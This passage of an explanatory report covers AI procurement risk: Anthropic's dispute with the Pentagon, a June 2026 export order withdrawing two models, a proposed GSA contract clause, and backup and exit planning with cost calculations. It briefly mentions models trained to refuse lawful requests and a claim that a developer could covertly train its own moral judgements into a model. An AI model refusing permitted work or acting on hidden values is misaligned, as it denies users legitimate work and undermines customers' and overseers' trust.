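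On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have announced a decision.

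### Whether the argument covers every model

The majority's argument depends on three facts: the supplier shapes each new version, the customer will need new versions, and the supplier refuses to allow some lawful use. The first two are true of every supplier of a hosted model. Claude Gov is a fairly weak example of supplier control because Anthropic could not access it once it was running, whereas a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change it overnight.

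The third condition can apply even when a supplier's contract permits all lawful uses, because developers also train their models to refuse some requests, as the disease agency discovered, and some of those requests will be lawful. The government argued in California that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into Claude whatever the contract said. Any developer could do that, so accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have removed that risk.

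The ruling lets the secretary decide which of these suppliers present a significant risk, but does not oblige the Pentagon to exclude them all. This discretion worries CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Its members sell to the government, so they have a direct interest in a narrower reading. Still, a test that nearly every AI supplier could fail does little to help a buyer tell a dangerous supplier from a safe one.

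An open-weight model would partly avoid this problem. The Pentagon could keep its copy and train it further without asking anyone, and under a permissive licence the developer could not forbid any use. But refusals can be part of the weights, as they are in DeepSeek's R1, and the Pentagon might still want the developer's next version.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The Pentagon chose to give up Claude, but in June many customers lost an Anthropic model they wanted to keep. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a possible jailbreak that adversaries might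 exploit. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic cut off every customer, Americans included, to avoid the difficulty of complying with such an order. The difficulty might be that doctors at a hospital in Ohio, for example, share one connection to the model, and Anthropic has no way of knowing which of them are Canadian. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

| Event in 2026 | Who lost access | Notice |
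|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Civilian agencies | None; some blocked Claude the same day |
| Pentagon removal order, 5 March | The military and its contractors | 180 days |
| Export-control order, 12 June | All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |

No public report seems to document harm to a particular hospital, company or foreign government from the June withdrawal. One reason may be that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it yet. The order also named only two models, and customers whose software still worked with an older Claude model could presumably switch back. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

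RUSI argues that the order showed allied countries that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. It expects the order to strengthen European efforts to build frontier models, and poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These plans began before June, so the order did not cause them, though it may have reinforced them.

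Trump said after a G7 meeting that month that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the Pentagon kept defending its designation of the company in court. A foreign ministry trying to judge whether its supplier was safe from further orders would have received conflicting answers from the US government. In October, Lawfare said that the June order and the new arrangements for government access to unreleased models together amounted to a de facto licensing system.

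### The proposed federal contract clause

Better contracts could settle some of these disputes before an agency adopts a model. GSA published a revision of its proposed AI clause in June 2026, after objections to the first draft and a meeting with interested parties. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the revision drew more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many of them critical.

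Much of the criticism concerns a *flow-down* requirement, which makes a contractor pass its duties to its suppliers. If a contractor builds an assistant on an open-weight model, the model's developer may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so it has no reason to sign anything. Nvidia argues that the clause would therefore shut open models out of federal contracts.

Palantir, a contractor that offers other companies' models through its platform, objects that it cannot answer for models it does not control. It wants GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it believes the agency has no authority to make a government-wide rule. An association of contractors also says its members cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial developer's staff from reading what users type.

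These companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Palantir would like less liability. But the problem they have identified is real, because a duty does little good if the company it falls on cannot carry it out. The clause could assign each duty to the company that controls what the duty covers. The contractor would protect the data and keep logs, and the developer would answer for training and give notice before withdrawing a version. An open-weight developer would not need the notice duty, because it cannot withdraw a copy.

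The rule could also make agencies more dependent on suppliers, which GSA wants to avoid. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that open models protect users from lock-in. An agency that could buy only closed models would have several suppliers to choose from, but it would have no copy of a model to keep if they all withdrew.

No contract would have prevented the June withdrawal, because a supplier has to obey its government, but a contract can require the supplier to return the customer's data, keep an older version available where the law allows, and help with the move. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon help with moving.

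### Ways to depend less on one supplier

An institution can keep a second supplier, hold an open-weight model in reserve, or plan how to work without AI. No one seems to have published what these measures cost a hospital or agency, so the calculations below use invented figures.

| Measure | Helps when | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | One company fails, raises its price or falls out with the government | Testing, training and another set of connections to secure | One government order can cover both |
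| Open-weight model in reserve | Suppliers or their governments cut off access | Computers, staff and updates | The model may be weaker, easier to hijack or banned |
| Tested exit plan | Any model becomes unavailable or unsafe | Staff time and regular practice | Work is slower without the model |

A second supplier need not cost much in licences, because the new OneGov agreements for ChatGPT and Claude have no minimum order. Most of the expense is in keeping the second model ready. If an agency uses AI for 40 tasks, and needs three days to test each one on the second model twice a year, it will spend

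40 × 3 × 2 = 240 staff days a year

That is slightly more than one full-time job. The agency could halve the bill by testing only its 20 most important tasks. Because of the Drift thefts, it should also avoid giving the second supplier a permanent access token for all the agency's records.

Having two American suppliers protects an American agency well, because its government has so far acted against one company at a time. A hospital in Lyon would be less protected, since a US export order could cover both suppliers. A European or open-weight model would be a better backup for the hospital, even if it performed less well.

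Keeping an open-weight model as a backup is more expensive. Running the full DeepSeek R1 costs a Chinese hospital an estimated $280,000 or more a year. A smaller model could be enough for an emergency if it only has to summarise records, and several hospitals could share one machine. Staff must still install security updates while the machine is idle. The Pentagon could not choose R1 or GLM-5.2, because Congress has banned Chinese models from Pentagon systems.

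An exit plan is useful whatever the cause of the loss. It starts with a list of the tasks that use the model, the products from other suppliers that contain it and the access tokens it holds. Three days after Trump's order, the health department was asking its staff which tasks used the model. The plan also includes the name of a person who can switch the model off and a description of how staff will do each task without it the next morning.

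Whether the plan is worth its price depends on how likely a loss is:

yearly value of the plan = chance of losing the model in a year × cost that the plan would avoid

Suppose a hospital group loses $50,000 a day in staff time when its assistant is unavailable. Losing access for 19 days, as happened in June, would cost $950,000. A plan that got staff working normally after four days would save $750,000. If the plan cost $75,000 a year, it would pay for itself if the chance of such an outage were at least 10% a year. The plan is easier to justify where losing the model could delay treatment, because this calculation leaves out harm to patients.

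An untested plan may not work, so the hospital could switch the assistant off for one quiet day every three months and have doctors write discharge letters without it. The doctors would lose some time, but the hospital would find out which templates had disappeared and which new doctors had never written a letter alone.
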